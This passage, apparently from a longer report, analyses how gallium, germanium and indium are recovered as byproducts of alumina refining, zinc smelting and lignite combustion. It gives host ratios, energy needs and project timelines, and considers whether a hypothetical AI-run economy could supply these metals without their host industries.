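Sunresin gives the concentration of gallium in the liquor as 100 to 300 parts per million, or very roughly 100 to 300 milligrams per litre. The liquor would have to go around the refinery circuit at least 36 times to reach 200 milligrams per litre. The concentration eventually levels off because some gallium leaves with the aluminium hydroxide, and more leaves as the concentration rises. In a refinery that doesn't recover gallium, each tonne of alumina eventually carries away nearly all of the 70 grams of gallium that dissolved with it.

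This accumulation makes recovery practical. A circuit that treats only a tenth of a liquor containing 100 to 300 milligrams of gallium per litre can draw on about two to five times as much gallium as the ore adds on each trip. The concentration then falls until the circuit and the alumina together remove gallium as fast as the ore adds it.

### The recovery circuit

Even after this build-up, the liquor contains about 250 times as much aluminium as gallium by weight, and the two metals are chemically similar. Refineries now separate them mainly by ion exchange, pumping a side stream of the liquor through columns of resin beads. The beads carry chemical groups, usually amidoximes, that hold gallium much more strongly than aluminium.

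*The Effective Separation of Gallium, Vanadium, and Aluminum* (2024) describes laboratory tests of JK, a Chinese resin, in an artificial Bayer liquor. JK took up more than 0.5 milligrams of gallium per gram of resin, while four of the alternatives tested took up less than 0.15, so an ordinary ion-exchange resin would not be adequate. After an hour at 25°C, JK had removed 78.3% of the gallium, 15.2% of the vanadium and 6.6% of the aluminium.

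Real liquor contains so much aluminium that even 6.6% of it would outweigh the gallium on the beads. A weak ammonia solution washed off more than 95% of the aluminium but less than 10% of the gallium. Hydrochloric acid then stripped 90.2% of the gallium from the resin but only about 10% of the vanadium. Multiplied together, these figures give a recovery of 64 to 71% of the gallium and about 1.5% of the vanadium per cycle. Gallium that the resin doesn't capture isn't necessarily lost, since it returns to the refinery with the liquor.

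The operator next precipitates gallium hydroxide from the acid, dissolves it in fresh caustic soda and passes a current through the solution:

Ga(OH)₄⁻ + 3 e⁻ → Ga + 4 OH⁻

Gallium melts at about 30°C, so it collects in a warm cell as a liquid. This crude metal needs further refining for electronics. The cells use little electricity. At four volts, with half the current wasted, they would use about 9 kilowatt-hours per kilogram of gallium, so the world's annual output of 900 tonnes would need a constant supply of roughly one megawatt.

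#### Vanadium and worn-out resin

In *Study of Adsorption Property of Ga(III) onto Strongly Basic Resin*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2016) name vanadium and resin breakdown as the major problems with industrial ion exchange. Vanadium from the bauxite also dissolves and builds up in the liquor. In the JK tests, warming the solution from 25 to 45°C raised vanadium uptake from 15.2 to 40.5% but barely changed gallium uptake. Liquor in a working refinery is usually warmer than 25°C, so the operator has to cool the side stream or remove more vanadium later.

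The resin wears out because it alternates between strong caustic soda and acid. JK's capacity fell from 0.82 to 0.76 milligrams per gram over five cycles, a loss of 7%. If the loss continued at that rate, capacity would halve after about 45 cycles. Five cycles in artificial liquor are too few to predict how long a commercial resin will last, and real liquor also contains organic matter that can foul the beads. But a gallium circuit needs regular deliveries of new resin, a specialised plastic with its own supply chain.

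An economy that could not make the resin could use older methods. Producers once deposited gallium directly from the liquor onto liquid mercury, which works because hydrogen does not form easily on mercury. The process was slow and lost a lot of mercury, and countries have since banned it. Another method uses carbon dioxide or lime to precipitate aluminium and gallium in stages. It is simple but slow, and it leaves an impure product and a lot of solid waste.

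### How much bauxite a tonne of gallium takes

At the average gallium content of 50 parts per million, the host ratio is:

1,000,000 ÷ 50 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 28,600 tonnes of bauxite per tonne of gallium

If the circuit recovered all the dissolved gallium, producing a tonne of gallium would take at least 25,000 tonnes or so of bauxite at 57 parts per million. Sunresin gives a range of 20 to 80 parts per million for ordinary bauxite, so the minimum could be from 18,000 to 71,000 tonnes, depending on the deposit. Choosing a richer deposit could therefore save more ore than improving the resin.

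Refineries produced about 150 million tonnes of alumina in 2025 from roughly 300 million tonnes of bauxite, which contained around 15,000 tonnes of gallium. About 10,500 tonnes of the gallium dissolved during refining, but producers sold only 900 tonnes, or 9% of the dissolved amount. If refineries recovered all the gallium that dissolves, 900 tonnes would require only 26 million tonnes of bauxite, enough to make 13 million tonnes of alumina. More than nine-tenths of the alumina industry could then close without reducing the supply of gallium, provided the remaining refineries had large enough gallium recovery circuits.

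A gallium circuit planned in Western Australia gives a more realistic estimate than full recovery. Alcoa, the American aluminium company, plans to build it at its Wagerup refinery, which can make about 2.9 million tonnes of alumina a year. Export Finance Australia, a government lender supporting the project, gives the circuit's capacity as 100 tonnes of gallium a year. If Wagerup's ore has an average gallium content, about 200 tonnes of gallium would dissolve there each year, and the circuit would recover about half of it. Nine such refineries, with about 17% of the world's alumina output, could match present gallium production.

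### Who runs a gallium circuit

The Wagerup circuit will have five production units in one building. It will process about 10% of the refinery's liquor and take up less than 2% of the site, according to Mining Technology. Australian Mining puts the expected jobs at up to 200 during construction and then around 20 full-time. A plant that runs day and night needs four or five crews, so even if all 20 people worked shifts, only four or five would be on site at a time.

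Their work would probably resemble that at other ion-exchange and electrolysis plants:

| Job | What it involves | What is usually automatic |
|---|---|---|
| Switching columns | Moving each column from loading to washing to stripping | Nearly all of it, with timed valves and pumps |
| Sampling | Measuring gallium and vanadium in the liquor and the acid | Flow and temperature readings; a laboratory often measures the metals |
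| Changing resin | Draining a column, flushing out the old beads and refilling it | Little beyond the pumping |
| Descaling | Removing aluminium hydroxide that crystallises in pipes as the liquor cools | Routine caustic washes, but not clearing a blocked pipe |
| Repairing leaks | Isolating a pipe of caustic soda, washing the area and replacing the seal | Detecting the leak and shutting the valves |
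| Tending cells | Drawing off liquid gallium and cleaning the electrodes | Controlling the current |

The jobs that still need people are mostly occasional repairs and cleaning, where a mistake can cause caustic burns. A robot would need to open equipment that has corroded or clogged slightly differently each time. These jobs are more like the awkward 1% of tasks in Lee's argument than the work of a column controller.

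The host refinery employs many more people than the gallium circuit. Alcoa's Kwinana refinery, a smaller plant in the same state, had about 800 employees in January 2024, when the company announced it would stop production there. Nine circuits like Wagerup's could produce all the world's gallium with about 180 workers. If the nine refineries had 800 employees each, they would employ over 7,000 people, not counting bauxite miners. A map of the supply chain like the one Cotra suggests would therefore show about 40 times as many workers if it included the refineries.

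### China's export controls

China's alumina refineries have most of the circuits that recover gallium, and the government has used this to restrict supply. It introduced export controls on gallium and germanium in August 2023 and banned exports of both to the United States in December 2024. In November 2025 it suspended the ban for one year.

The average price of US gallium imports was $432 a kilogram in 2022. It fell to $365 in 2023, the year the controls began, then rose to $439 in 2024 and $580 in 2025. The 2025 average was only about a third above the 2022 average, though individual sales can be priced much higher than the annual average.

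American companies also imported more gallium under the ban. Schnebele estimates that metal imports rose from 11 tonnes in 2024 to 25 tonnes in 2025. Producers outside China made only about 9 tonnes of new gallium in 2025, all of it in Japan and Russia. At least 16 tonnes of the American imports must therefore have come from scrap, old stocks or Chinese metal, some of which may have passed through other countries. This makes the ban a poor test of what would happen if Chinese production stopped.

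Host plants were also available. Germany and Kazakhstan still refine alumina, but Kazakhstan stopped recovering gallium in 2013 and Germany in 2016. Schnebele lists about 100 tonnes a year of unused capacity in Germany, Hungary, Kazakhstan, South Korea and Ukraine. China can produce 1,600 tonnes a year and made about 900 in 2025. Chinese refiners could therefore increase their output and push the price down, which is a risk for any company that builds a new circuit. That risk helps explain why governments are paying for the new projects.

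### How fast new circuits are arriving

In August 2025, Alcoa and its Japanese partners aimed to make a final investment decision on the gallium project by the end of that year and begin production in 2026, according to Automotive World's *Alcoa explores feasibility of gallium critical mineral production in Western Australia*. Alcoa and the Australian, American and Japanese governments did not make the decision until after May 2026, and construction still had not started. The project missed its first deadline by at least five months even though it had a working refinery, the support of three governments and no need for more bauxite.

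Metlen, a Greek metals and energy company, announced in January 2025 that it would add gallium recovery to its alumina refinery. It planned to reach 50 tonnes of gallium a year in 2028 and to expand its bauxite mining and alumina production. Together, Metlen and Alcoa could produce 150 tonnes a year, a sixth of world output, from two existing refineries.

A project in Quebec is at an earlier stage. By May 2025, the mining company Rio Tinto and the American metals refiner Indium Corporation had extracted their first gallium from bauxite processed at Rio Tinto's Vaudreuil refinery, according to IBJ's *First gallium extraction from Rio Tinto/Indium alumina refining process* (2025). They extracted it at Indium Corporation's research laboratory in New York State. Companies have also announced projects in Kazakhstan and South Korea.

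These schedules suggest that adding a gallium circuit to an existing refinery takes about three years, most of which may go to financing, permits and design. This estimate is based on plans, because none of these projects had reached commercial production in 2025. AI systems that already controlled a refinery would not need financing, but they would still have to build the columns and cells and get a supply of resin.

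### Gallium from waste

Zinc processing is the other current source of gallium. Some American zinc ores contain up to 50 parts per million of gallium, as much as average bauxite. *The Development And Implementation Of Industrial Hydrometallurgical Gallium And Germanium Recovery* (2008) describes a pilot plant built by the mining company Pasminco and Montana Tech to recover both metals at a zinc operation in Tennessee. In a Montana Tech thesis, Fayram (2013) tested ways to leach gallium from residue at the Clarksville zinc refinery and purify it. The United States has recovered no primary gallium since 1987, so neither project led to American production.

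Old mining waste stays available after the industry that produced it has closed, whereas a chipmaker using residue from a working zinc smelter would depend on zinc production instead of alumina refining. Ames National Laboratory's *Recovery, separation of gallium and germanium from zinc tailings* reports research on waste from Tar Creek, an abandoned mining district in the central United States. Researchers at Missouri University of Science and Technology concentrated the gallium and germanium by flotation, then roasted and leached the material. They recovered more than 90% of each metal, though the demonstration does not establish how the process would perform on millions of tonnes.

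Red mud could be a much larger source. Refineries have accumulated about 4 billion tonnes of it. If 30% of the gallium in bauxite stays in the mud, each tonne contains around 25 grams, and the total is roughly 100,000 tonnes, more than a century of production at the present rate. The mud is already ground and sitting in ponds, so nobody would have to mine it. But it contains less gallium than bauxite does, and that gallium is in the part of the ore that hot caustic soda didn't dissolve. Acid could dissolve it, but would also dissolve a lot of iron. The US Department of War has granted a company $29.9 million towards a demonstration plant in Louisiana that will recover gallium and scandium from industrial waste, according to Schnebele. Recovering gallium from red mud will remain unproven until a plant like this has run for a while.

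### The Apex mine

The Apex mine in southwestern Utah is the best evidence that gallium production does not require alumina or zinc. Miners worked it for copper on and off from 1884 to 1962. The ore also contained gallium and germanium in iron minerals that formed as the original sulfides weathered.

Musto Explorations, a Canadian company, acquired the Apex property in early 1982. According to *The Apex Project* (Swinkels, 1986), the pilot plant followed later that year, the decision to go ahead came in late 1983, and the full plant started up in October 1985. The project therefore went from exploration to a working plant in less than four years, about two of them after the decision. That is similar to the schedule for a new circuit at an existing refinery, although Apex was tiny.

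The plant dissolved the ore in sulfuric acid. The mineral that held most of the gallium was jarosite, which breaks down as follows:

2 KFe₃(SO₄)₂(OH)₆ + 6 H₂SO₄ → 3 Fe₂(SO₄)₃ + 12 H₂O + K₂SO₄

Western Mining History's *Apex*, which reproduces a USGS record, reports that half the gallium metal was 99.99% pure and half 99.9999%. Apex therefore did not need an outside smelter to finish its gallium, but it sold its copper as an impure powder, containing 12% arsenic, which went to a smelter in Spain for finishing.

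#### Poor recovery

The plant had trouble from the start. The mining magazine Paydirt reported in February 1987 that the plant's operator was struggling to recover both metals, and in April that the problems were easing. The operator went bankrupt in 1988, and the mine closed in early September, according to The Northern Miner's *Hecla purchasing Apex mine in Utah*. Hecla, an American mining company, bought the mine for $5.5 million in 1989 and ran it again in the 1990s.

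In its best year, Apex processed 10,270 tons of ore and produced 5,634 pounds of germanium. Webb (2026), in *Teck vends Utah's Apex mine to Blue Moon*, reports 1,645 pounds of gallium. Semiconductor Today's *Blue Moon to acquire Apex germanium and gallium mine from Teck* (2026) gives 164 pounds, which looks like the same number with its last digit missing.

A 1989 feasibility study estimated that the ore contained 0.046% gallium and 0.1% germanium. If the best year's ore matched that estimate, the plant recovered only about 17% of its gallium and 27% of its germanium, even using Webb's higher figure. Researchers who leached Apex ore with acid in a laboratory in the late 1980s dissolved about 95% of the gallium and up to 65% of the germanium, according to 911Metallurgist's *Germanium Gallium Ore Leaching with Sulfuric Acid*. The difference may come from the steps after leaching, since Hecla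 planned to replace the operator's precipitation method with solvent extraction.

Even with this poor recovery, Apex used about 12.5 tonnes of ore per kilogram of gallium, less than half the minimum needed with average bauxite. With full recovery, it would have used 2.2 tonnes.

#### A small deposit that is mostly worth mining for germanium

USGS describes gallium and germanium as the primary products of the Apex mine. But at average 2025 prices, the germanium in a tonne of the 1989 ore would be worth about $4,100 and the gallium about $270. By the revenue test that Nassar and colleagues used, gallium at Apex would now be a byproduct of germanium.

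This matters less for an economy that ignores prices, but the size of the deposit matters a great deal. A 2018 estimate gives one million tonnes of ore at 0.033% gallium, or 330 tonnes of metal. Even if all of it were recovered, that would be less than five months of world production. The deposit could last much longer if it supplied only chipmakers' most essential uses. A growing industry would still have to find more deposits like it, but its grades are 10 to 100 times those of most gallium and germanium deposits, according to Semiconductor Today.

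Blue Moon Metals, a Canadian company, completed its purchase of Apex in March 2026 and hopes to reopen it. Blue Moon's chief executive told Fastmarkets' *Blue Moon Apex deal underscores gallium, germanium supply push, refining gap* that the time to produce both metals in the West was "right now". Blue Moon Metals (2026) reported in June that the first 100-kilogram sample contained 0.0273% gallium and 0.18% germanium. The company still had to work out how to process the ore, although the first plant had opened about 40 years earlier.

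### Running a refinery for gallium alone

An economy with no rich gallium deposit and no use for aluminium could still run the Bayer process just for gallium and throw away the aluminium hydroxide. It would have to keep the precipitation step, because the liquor has to lose its aluminium before it can dissolve more ore.

Refineries use roughly 10 gigajoules of energy per tonne of alumina, mostly as heat. Producing 900 tonnes of gallium a year this way would mean making at least 13 million tonnes of unwanted alumina, which would take about 130 million gigajoules, or a constant 4 gigawatts. Skipping the kiln, which turns hydroxide into alumina, might reduce this to 3 gigawatts.

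That is about ten times the power a dedicated neon industry would need, but the materials would be a bigger problem than the power. Producing each kilogram of gallium would leave about 20 tonnes of aluminium hydroxide as well as the red mud, and the plant would have to keep replacing the caustic soda lost with them.

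## Germanium and indium from zinc smelting and coal ash

Zinc ore contains traces of germanium and indium. Smelters have to keep both out of their zinc, so they collect them in a residue, which many smelters bury. Germanium also occurs in coal. A few deposits of lignite, a soft brown coal, contain so much germanium that it is worth more than the fuel, but indium has no comparable source.

### Where the two metals leave the zinc

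Zinc miners grind their ore and float off a concentrate that is mostly sphalerite, or zinc sulfide. Germanium and indium replace a few of the zinc atoms in sphalerite crystals, so they travel to the smelter with the zinc. Most smelters use roasting, leaching and electrolysis. The smelter in Clarksville, Tennessee, has worked this way since 1978, according to *Clarksville Smelter*, a page by the plant's former owner, Nyrstar.

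Roasting turns the sulfide into zinc oxide, called calcine, and sends sulfur dioxide to an acid plant. 911Metallurgist's *Germanium Extraction from Zinc Hydrometallurgy* describes the leaching steps that follow. The smelter first treats about 70% of the calcine with sulfuric acid at a pH of 4.5:

ZnO + H₂SO₄ → ZnSO₄ + H₂O

Zinc stays dissolved at that pH, but iron precipitates as a hydroxide and carries most of the germanium and indium into the residue of this step, the neutral leach. The residue still contains some zinc, so the smelter leaches it again in weak acid. This also dissolves some germanium, which precipitates with the iron when the smelter neutralises the solution.

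The zinc solution goes on to purification, where zinc powder displaces copper, cadmium and any remaining germanium. Electrolysis then deposits the zinc and regenerates the acid for the next batch of calcine:

2 ZnSO₄ + 2 H₂O → 2 Zn + 2 H₂SO₄ + O₂

Even traces of germanium would spoil this last step by causing hydrogen to form on the electrode in place of zinc. A smelter therefore has to remove the germanium even if nobody wants it, much as an oil refinery has to remove sulfur. Unlike the sulfur, which leaves the refinery nearly pure, the removed germanium is still mixed with far larger amounts of iron, lead and zinc.

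Many smelters also use hot, strong acid to extract the remaining zinc from the residue. They then precipitate the iron as jarosite or goethite, and some of the indium and germanium precipitates with it. Smelters mostly put these wastes in open landfills without extracting the valuable elements, according to *A comprehensive review of processing strategies for iron precipitation residues*.

### From residue to germanium

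Zinc residues that refiners treat for germanium usually contain 0.2 to 0.5% germanium. Some plants first heat the residue with coke in a rotating kiln. Zinc, indium and part of the germanium evaporate, and filters collect them as an oxide dust.

The refiner leaches the dust or residue with sulfuric acid. Germanium in oxides and sulfides dissolves fairly easily, but germanium in silicates may need hydrofluoric acid. Any silica that dissolves can set into a gel and clog the filters. *A Review Of Gallium And Germanium Recovery From Industrial Solid Residues* (Oteng et al., 2026) lists this gel among five barriers to industrial use. The others are variable raw material, the amount of iron, aluminium and silicon, poor data on recycling the reagents, and too few pilot plants.

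The next step separates germanium from the other dissolved metals. Chinese refiners often add tannic acid, which binds germanium and precipitates it. Tannic acid also binds other metals, so the refiner needs a lot of it and gets a low-grade concentrate. Tannic acid comes from plants, mainly from galls and seed pods, so an economy without farming would probably use solvent extraction instead. In that method, an oily liquid containing a synthetic reagent takes up the germanium, and a second solution strips it out.

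Strong hydrochloric acid then turns the germanium in the concentrate into germanium tetrachloride:

GeO₂ + 4 HCl → GeCl₄ + 2 H₂O

Germanium tetrachloride boils at about 84°C, so the refiner can distil it away from the zinc, iron and lead. Arsenic is the hardest impurity to remove because its chloride also has a fairly low boiling point, 130°C. Adding chlorine converts the arsenic to a form that stays behind during distillation. Further distillation makes the liquid pure enough for optical fibre makers to use directly.

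To make metal, the refiner reacts the tetrachloride with water and heats the resulting oxide in hydrogen:

GeCl₄ + 2 H₂O → GeO₂ + 4 HCl

GeO₂ + 2 H₂ → Ge + 2 H₂O

For electronics, the refiner also passes a narrow molten zone along a bar of the metal, and most impurities move with the melt to one end. Only the equipment that makes the concentrate depends on whether the germanium comes from zinc, coal or scrap, and all the steps from the tetrachloride onwards are the same.

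Adding that equipment can reduce the host plant's output. At Clarksville, germanium recovery slowed the roaster and lowered zinc production, according to USGS's *Minerals Yearbook—2013*.

### How much zinc a tonne of germanium takes

Fayram (2013), in *The Development and Implementation of Industrial Hydrometallurgical Gallium Recovery*, gives figures for Clarksville that allow a host ratio for germanium too. The Gordonsville mine sent the smelter about 95,000 short tons of concentrate a year, and 65.5% of it was zinc. Leaching left about 7,000 tons of residue containing 0.4% germanium:

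7,000 × 0.004 = 28 tons of germanium

95,000 ÷ 28 ≈ 3,400 tons of concentrate per ton of germanium

3,400 × 0.655 ≈ 2,200 tons of zinc per ton of germanium

The annual total of 28 short tons (about 25 tonnes) is fairly close to the smelter's reported capacity of 20 tonnes a year, if USGS was counting germanium content. These ratios leave out losses after the residue stage, and Tennessee's ores are richer in germanium than most. The table compares the ratios with those for other sources, also before losses.

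| Material | Germanium | Material per tonne of germanium |
|---|---|---|
| Gordonsville zinc concentrate | about 0.03% | 3,400 t |
| Sphalerite at the lowest grade worth treating | 0.01% | 10,000 t |
| Germanium-rich lignite at the lowest grade worth treating | 0.02% | 5,000 t |
| Zinc refinery residue | 0.04 to 0.5% | 200 to 2,500 t |
| Coal fly ash used for germanium | 0.05 to 1.7% | 60 to 2,000 t |

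The two lowest workable grades come from *On the geological availability of germanium*, which estimates how much germanium refiners could recover with current technology. Sphalerite at its lowest workable grade would yield about 6,700 tonnes of zinc for each tonne of germanium.

World demand for germanium was about 343 tonnes in 2025, according to an estimate in a September 2026 Reuters story carried by Kitco. Getting that much from zinc ore like Gordonsville's would also produce about 760,000 tonnes of zinc, or 6% of the roughly 13 million tonnes the world produces a year. With ore at the threshold grade, it would produce 2.3 million tonnes of zinc, or 18%. If refiners lost half the germanium, both shares would double.

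Electrolysis uses roughly 3,200 kilowatt-hours per tonne of zinc, so an economy that ran smelters like Clarksville only for germanium would need a constant 280 megawatts to deposit those 760,000 tonnes. That is less than a tenth of the power needed to run alumina refineries for the world's gallium.

The price of germanium has also risen so much that zinc may no longer be the more valuable product in Tennessee. A tonne of Gordonsville concentrate contains 295 grams of germanium and about $2,000 worth of zinc, at a zinc price of $3,000 a tonne. The germanium was worth about $400 at the 2023 price and $1,200 at the 2025 average. By September 2026, according to Kitco, gallium and germanium prices were nine or ten times their 2023 levels, which would make the germanium in a tonne of concentrate worth close to $4,000.

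Those values assume the seller recovers all the germanium and gets the price of pure metal. Clarksville sold a crude concentrate that a refiner still had to process, so it earned less. This may help explain why the Tennessee mines stayed shut in 2024 and 2025 while the price climbed.

### Germanium that nobody recovers

Much more germanium passes through smelters and power stations than refiners sell. HZDR's *Annual Production of Gallium und Germanium could be much higher* reports Max Frenzel's estimate, with 95% probability, that producers could extract 1,200 to 4,300 tonnes a year from all sources, including coal. Roughly 900 to 4,000 tonnes a year therefore go unrecovered.

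The amount in zinc residues is harder to estimate. *On the geological availability of germanium* finds at least 7,000 tonnes of recoverable germanium in proven zinc reserves. At the present rate of mining, those reserves would last a little under 20 years, so at least 350 tonnes of recoverable germanium should reach smelters each year. Zinc residues provided between half and 70% of newly produced germanium in the mid-2010s. If that still holds, refiners now get at most 240 tonnes a year from them, and smelters discard at least 110 tonnes. Smelters probably discard more than that, because the reserve estimate leaves out zinc ores below the threshold grade.

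Recovery can also stop after a plant has shown that the process works. Finland produced 13 tonnes of germanium in 2015 from zinc refinery residues, using imported raw materials, but has produced very little since 2016, according to the Finnish geological survey (GTK, 2023).

Higher prices are bringing some zinc producers into the germanium market. Titan Mining expects to start recovering germanium at its zinc operation in New York State by the end of 2026, at 2.5 to 3 tonnes a year. Kitco reports that new projects in Canada, South Korea and the United States should help raise refining capacity outside China to 126 tonnes by 2030. That would cover about 48% of expected demand outside China.

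### Indium

To recover indium, refiners dissolve the neutral leach residue in hot acid and convert the iron to a form that the extraction solvent leaves behind. The solvent takes up the indium, hydrochloric acid strips it out, and plates of zinc or aluminium displace it as a spongy metal:

2 In³⁺ + 3 Zn → 2 In + 3 Zn²⁺

Refiners then melt the sponge and purify it by electrolysis.

The zinc deposits that supply indium contain from less than 1 to 100 parts per million of it, according to USGS. Producing a tonne of indium therefore takes at least 10,000 tonnes of ore from the richest deposits and over a million from the poorest. World refineries produced about 1,100 tonnes of indium in 2025, or one tonne for every 12,000 tonnes of zinc.

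*Assessing the global availability of by-product metals* finds that producers could extract much more gallium, germanium and indium than they do. Indium production was growing the fastest of the three relative to what was available, so indium has less unused supply left than the others. Copper and tin sulfides also contain indium, but recovering it from most of those deposits has not been economic.

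No mine currently produces indium as its main product, and coal is not a substitute source. An economy that stopped smelting zinc would have to depend on old residues and scrap for its indium. Most indium goes into transparent coatings for flat-panel displays, and refiners in Japan and South Korea already recover it from coating waste. AI systems without people would have little use for screens, so they could reserve the metal for lasers and light detectors.

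### Lignite mined for its germanium

The germanium in lignite probably arrived while the coal was still peat. Groundwater carried dissolved germanium out of nearby rock, and the peat's organic matter trapped it. When a furnace burns the lignite, much of the germanium evaporates as an oxide. It condenses on the finest ash particles as the smoke cools, and filters collect them.

Burning the coal is enough to concentrate its germanium several times. If lignite contains 200 grams of germanium per tonne and leaves a fifth of its weight as ash, the ash averages 0.1% germanium, and the fine fly ash can be richer. The refiner can treat this ash with hydrochloric acid and distil off the germanium tetrachloride as before.

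In the mid-2010s, between 30 and 50% of newly produced germanium came from lignite in China, Russia and Uzbekistan, according to USGS (2015). China's best-known deposits are near Lincang in Yunnan and in Inner Mongolia. The largest deposit known in 2013, in Inner Mongolia's Yimin coal field, held roughly 4,000 tonnes of germanium.

#### Which product pays for the mine

GTK states that there are no primary germanium ores anywhere in the world. This is hard to reconcile with the Apex mine, and with the value of the richest lignites. At the threshold grade of 200 grams per tonne, the germanium in a tonne of lignite is worth:

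200 g × $1.39 ≈ $280 at the 2023 price

200 g × $4.10 = $820 at the 2025 price

Lignite sells as fuel for perhaps $20 to $40 a tonne. Even if the refiner recovered only half the germanium, that half would have earned at least three times as much as the fuel in 2023 and ten times as much in 2025. Germanium would therefore be the main product by Nassar and colleagues' revenue test. It would probably pass their stricter test too, because the fuel price already has to cover the cost of mining and the chemical plant handles only the ash.

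At Lincang, a germanium producer, Lincang Xinyuan, mines the lignite and burns it to get the ash, so germanium is the main product and heat is the byproduct. The evidence that mines were opened for germanium is weaker in Inner Mongolia. The same coal field can supply both power stations and germanium refiners, and the value of the germanium doesn't show which customer a particular mine was opened for.

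Whether germanium or electricity is the main product depends on how much germanium the coal contains. If half the germanium were recovered and sold at the 2023 price, a tonne of coal would need to contain about 43 grams for the recovered germanium to be worth as much as $30 of fuel. Ordinary coal contains only a few grams per tonne, so germanium from an ordinary power station would still be a byproduct of electricity.

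#### One large mine would be enough

Lignite at the threshold grade has a host ratio of 5,000 to 1, or 10,000 to 1 if refiners lose half the germanium. At the higher ratio, the 343 tonnes of germanium used in 2025 would take about 3.4 million tonnes of lignite, less than 0.04% of the coal the world burns and about enough to fuel one 600-megawatt power station for a year. An economy that burned lignite for germanium could also use the electricity, whereas running an alumina refinery just for gallium consumes energy.

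Germanium can therefore be produced without zinc smelting or the wider coal industry. Producers already use this process commercially, on a much larger scale than Apex reached.

The supply of suitable lignite is less certain. At 343 tonnes a year, Yimin's 4,000 tonnes would last less than 12 years even with full recovery. *On the geological availability of germanium* estimates at least 112,000 tonnes of recoverable germanium in proven coal reserves above the threshold grade, enough for over 300 years. But this estimate comes from a statistical analysis of published coal samples. If Yimin is still the largest deposit, dozens of others would have to make up the rest, and many of those have yet to be found.

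Umicore, a large Belgian refiner, has been trying for other reasons to replace germanium from coal with germanium from recycling and mining waste, according to Project Blue's *Gécamines prepares to ship first germanium concentrates from the DRC to Belgium* (2024).

### The ponds at Clarksville

Korea Zinc, the world's largest zinc smelting company, completed its purchase of the Clarksville smelter in April 2026. The site's five ponds hold about 620,000 tonnes of smelting waste, from which the company plans to recover germanium, gallium and indium, according to S&P Global's *Korea Zinc launches Crucible Zinc to build US critical metals smelter* (2026). The company's chief executive told Longley and Lorinc that processing the waste would take six or seven years (*Korea Zinc says US smelter's waste pile has $3 billion in metal*, 2026).

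Korea Zinc has not published a germanium grade for the ponds, but it is very unlikely to be as high as the 0.4% in Fayram's residue. At that grade, the ponds would contain about 2,500 tonnes of germanium, more than seven years of world demand, and the germanium alone would be worth more than $21,000 per tonne of waste at the October 2025 price of $5,380 a kilogram. The chief executive valued all the metal in the ponds at just over $3 billion, or about $5,000 per ton of waste.

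If the whole $3 billion were germanium at that price, the ponds would contain about 560 tonnes, or 20 months of world demand. The real amount is probably lower, because the valuation also covers zinc, lead, copper and silver. It could be higher if the company used a lower germanium price or counted only what it expected to recover. A low grade is plausible, because the smelter used to sell its richest residue.

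Spread over six or seven years, 560 tonnes of germanium would supply at most about a quarter of world demand each year. The ponds would be much more useful to an economy that needed germanium only for chips and optical links.

Clarksville is not a clear example of recovery without a host, though. According to Korea Zinc, the new plant will be a full smelter that takes in about 1.1 million tonnes of raw materials a year and makes 540,000 tonnes of products. At the planned pace, pond waste would be only about 8% of those raw materials. The company also intends to use ore from two local mines.

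The waste has gone unprocessed for decades, and the equipment to process it won't be ready for several more years. The project cleared its environmental assessment in September 2026 and should begin test operations in 2029 and commercial production in 2030, according to The Korea Times' *Korea Zinc's US project clears environmental impact assessment* (2026).

### The slag heap in Lubumbashi

Big Hill, in the Congolese city of Lubumbashi, is a heap of slag left by copper smelting. Argus' *DRC miner to make first germanium concentrates shipment* (2024) puts it at around 10 million tonnes. MetalsWire's *Gécamines Subsidiary Signs Partnership with Umicore to Valorize Germanium in DRC* (2024) gives 14 million, which may include slag that the operator has already removed.

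STL, a unit of the state mining company Gécamines, opened a plant there in 2023 to recover germanium, zinc oxide, copper and cobalt. STL ships a germanium concentrate to Belgium, where Umicore refines it. Umicore also provided technical help and described the first shipment, in late 2024, as part of a gradual increase in production.

That increase has been slow. The plant can make around 30 tonnes of germanium a year but produced only four or five in 2025, according to Semafor's *Belgium backs major germanium plant in DR Congo*. Engineering News' *Congo eyes 30% of germanium's global output by tapping new plant* reported that STL claimed 30% of world supply on its website when the plant opened. Semafor says the plant could meet up to 15% of demand at full capacity, and 30 tonnes would be about 9% of the 343 tonnes estimated for 2025. These shares differ partly because few producers report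 their output, which makes estimates of the world total hard to check.

How long the heap will last depends on its germanium grade, which the company reports do not give. Each 100 grams of recoverable germanium per tonne would yield 1,000 tonnes from 10 million tonnes of slag, enough to run the plant at full capacity for 33 years or supply the world for about three.

Big Hill is better evidence than Clarksville that germanium recovery can continue without its original host industry. STL needs acid, electricity and a refinery for its concentrate, but it doesn't need a zinc or copper smelter to produce more slag. Sales of copper, cobalt and zinc help pay for the plant, so germanium alone might not cover the cost at ordinary prices.

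Old heaps could give a growing AI economy time to open new sources, though perhaps not much. Suppose Clarksville yielded 560 tonnes of germanium and Big Hill 1,000. If germanium use started at the 2025 level and doubled every year, as output does in Binder's models, the two would last about two and a half years.

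## Arsenic, selenium, tellurium, ruthenium and iridium from copper and platinum

Copper ore contains traces of arsenic, selenium and tellurium, and South African platinum ore contains traces of ruthenium and iridium. Arsenic is easy to produce without copper, and a Swedish gold mine produces some tellurium. Ruthenium and iridium production depends more on other metals, because nobody now mines either in quantity without also mining platinum or palladium. The price of ruthenium tripled in the year to March 2026, but South Africa's platinum mines were producing less.

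### From copper ore to anode slime

Copper sulfide ore usually contains less than 1% copper. A concentrator grinds the ore and floats off the copper minerals. About 90% of the tellurium in the ore leaves with the waste at this stage, according to an estimate cited in *Sulfide Tailings as Potential Secondary Sources of Critical Minerals*. Much of that tellurium is in specks less than 10 micrometres wide inside grains of pyrite, which the operator wants to leave behind.

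A smelter heats the concentrate above 1,200°C with oxygen and silica. Iron combines with the silica as slag, and the copper collects in a molten sulfide called matte. A converter burns off the remaining iron and sulfur. After a final furnace treatment, the smelter casts the copper into thick slabs called anodes. The anodes from a smelter in Miami, Arizona, weigh about 390 kilograms each and are 99.8% copper, according to USGS.

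The refinery hangs the anodes in a bath of copper sulfate and sulfuric acid and passes a current through it. Copper dissolves from the anode and deposits on a cathode:

Cu → Cu²⁺ + 2 e⁻ (anode)

Cu²⁺ + 2 e⁻ → Cu (cathode)

Gold and silver don't dissolve at the voltage the refinery uses, and neither do the compounds that selenium and tellurium form with copper and silver. They sink to the bottom of the tank as a sludge called anode slime, which contains more than 98% of the anode's tellurium.

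### Arsenic from flue dust

Much of the arsenic leaves earlier, in the smelter, because its oxide evaporates in the furnaces. As the gas cools, arsenic trioxide condenses on the dust, and filters collect it. A plant can recover it by heating the dust until the trioxide evaporates again and condensing it in a separate chamber. Carbon then reduces it to metal:

2 As₂O₃ + 3 C → 4 As + 3 CO₂

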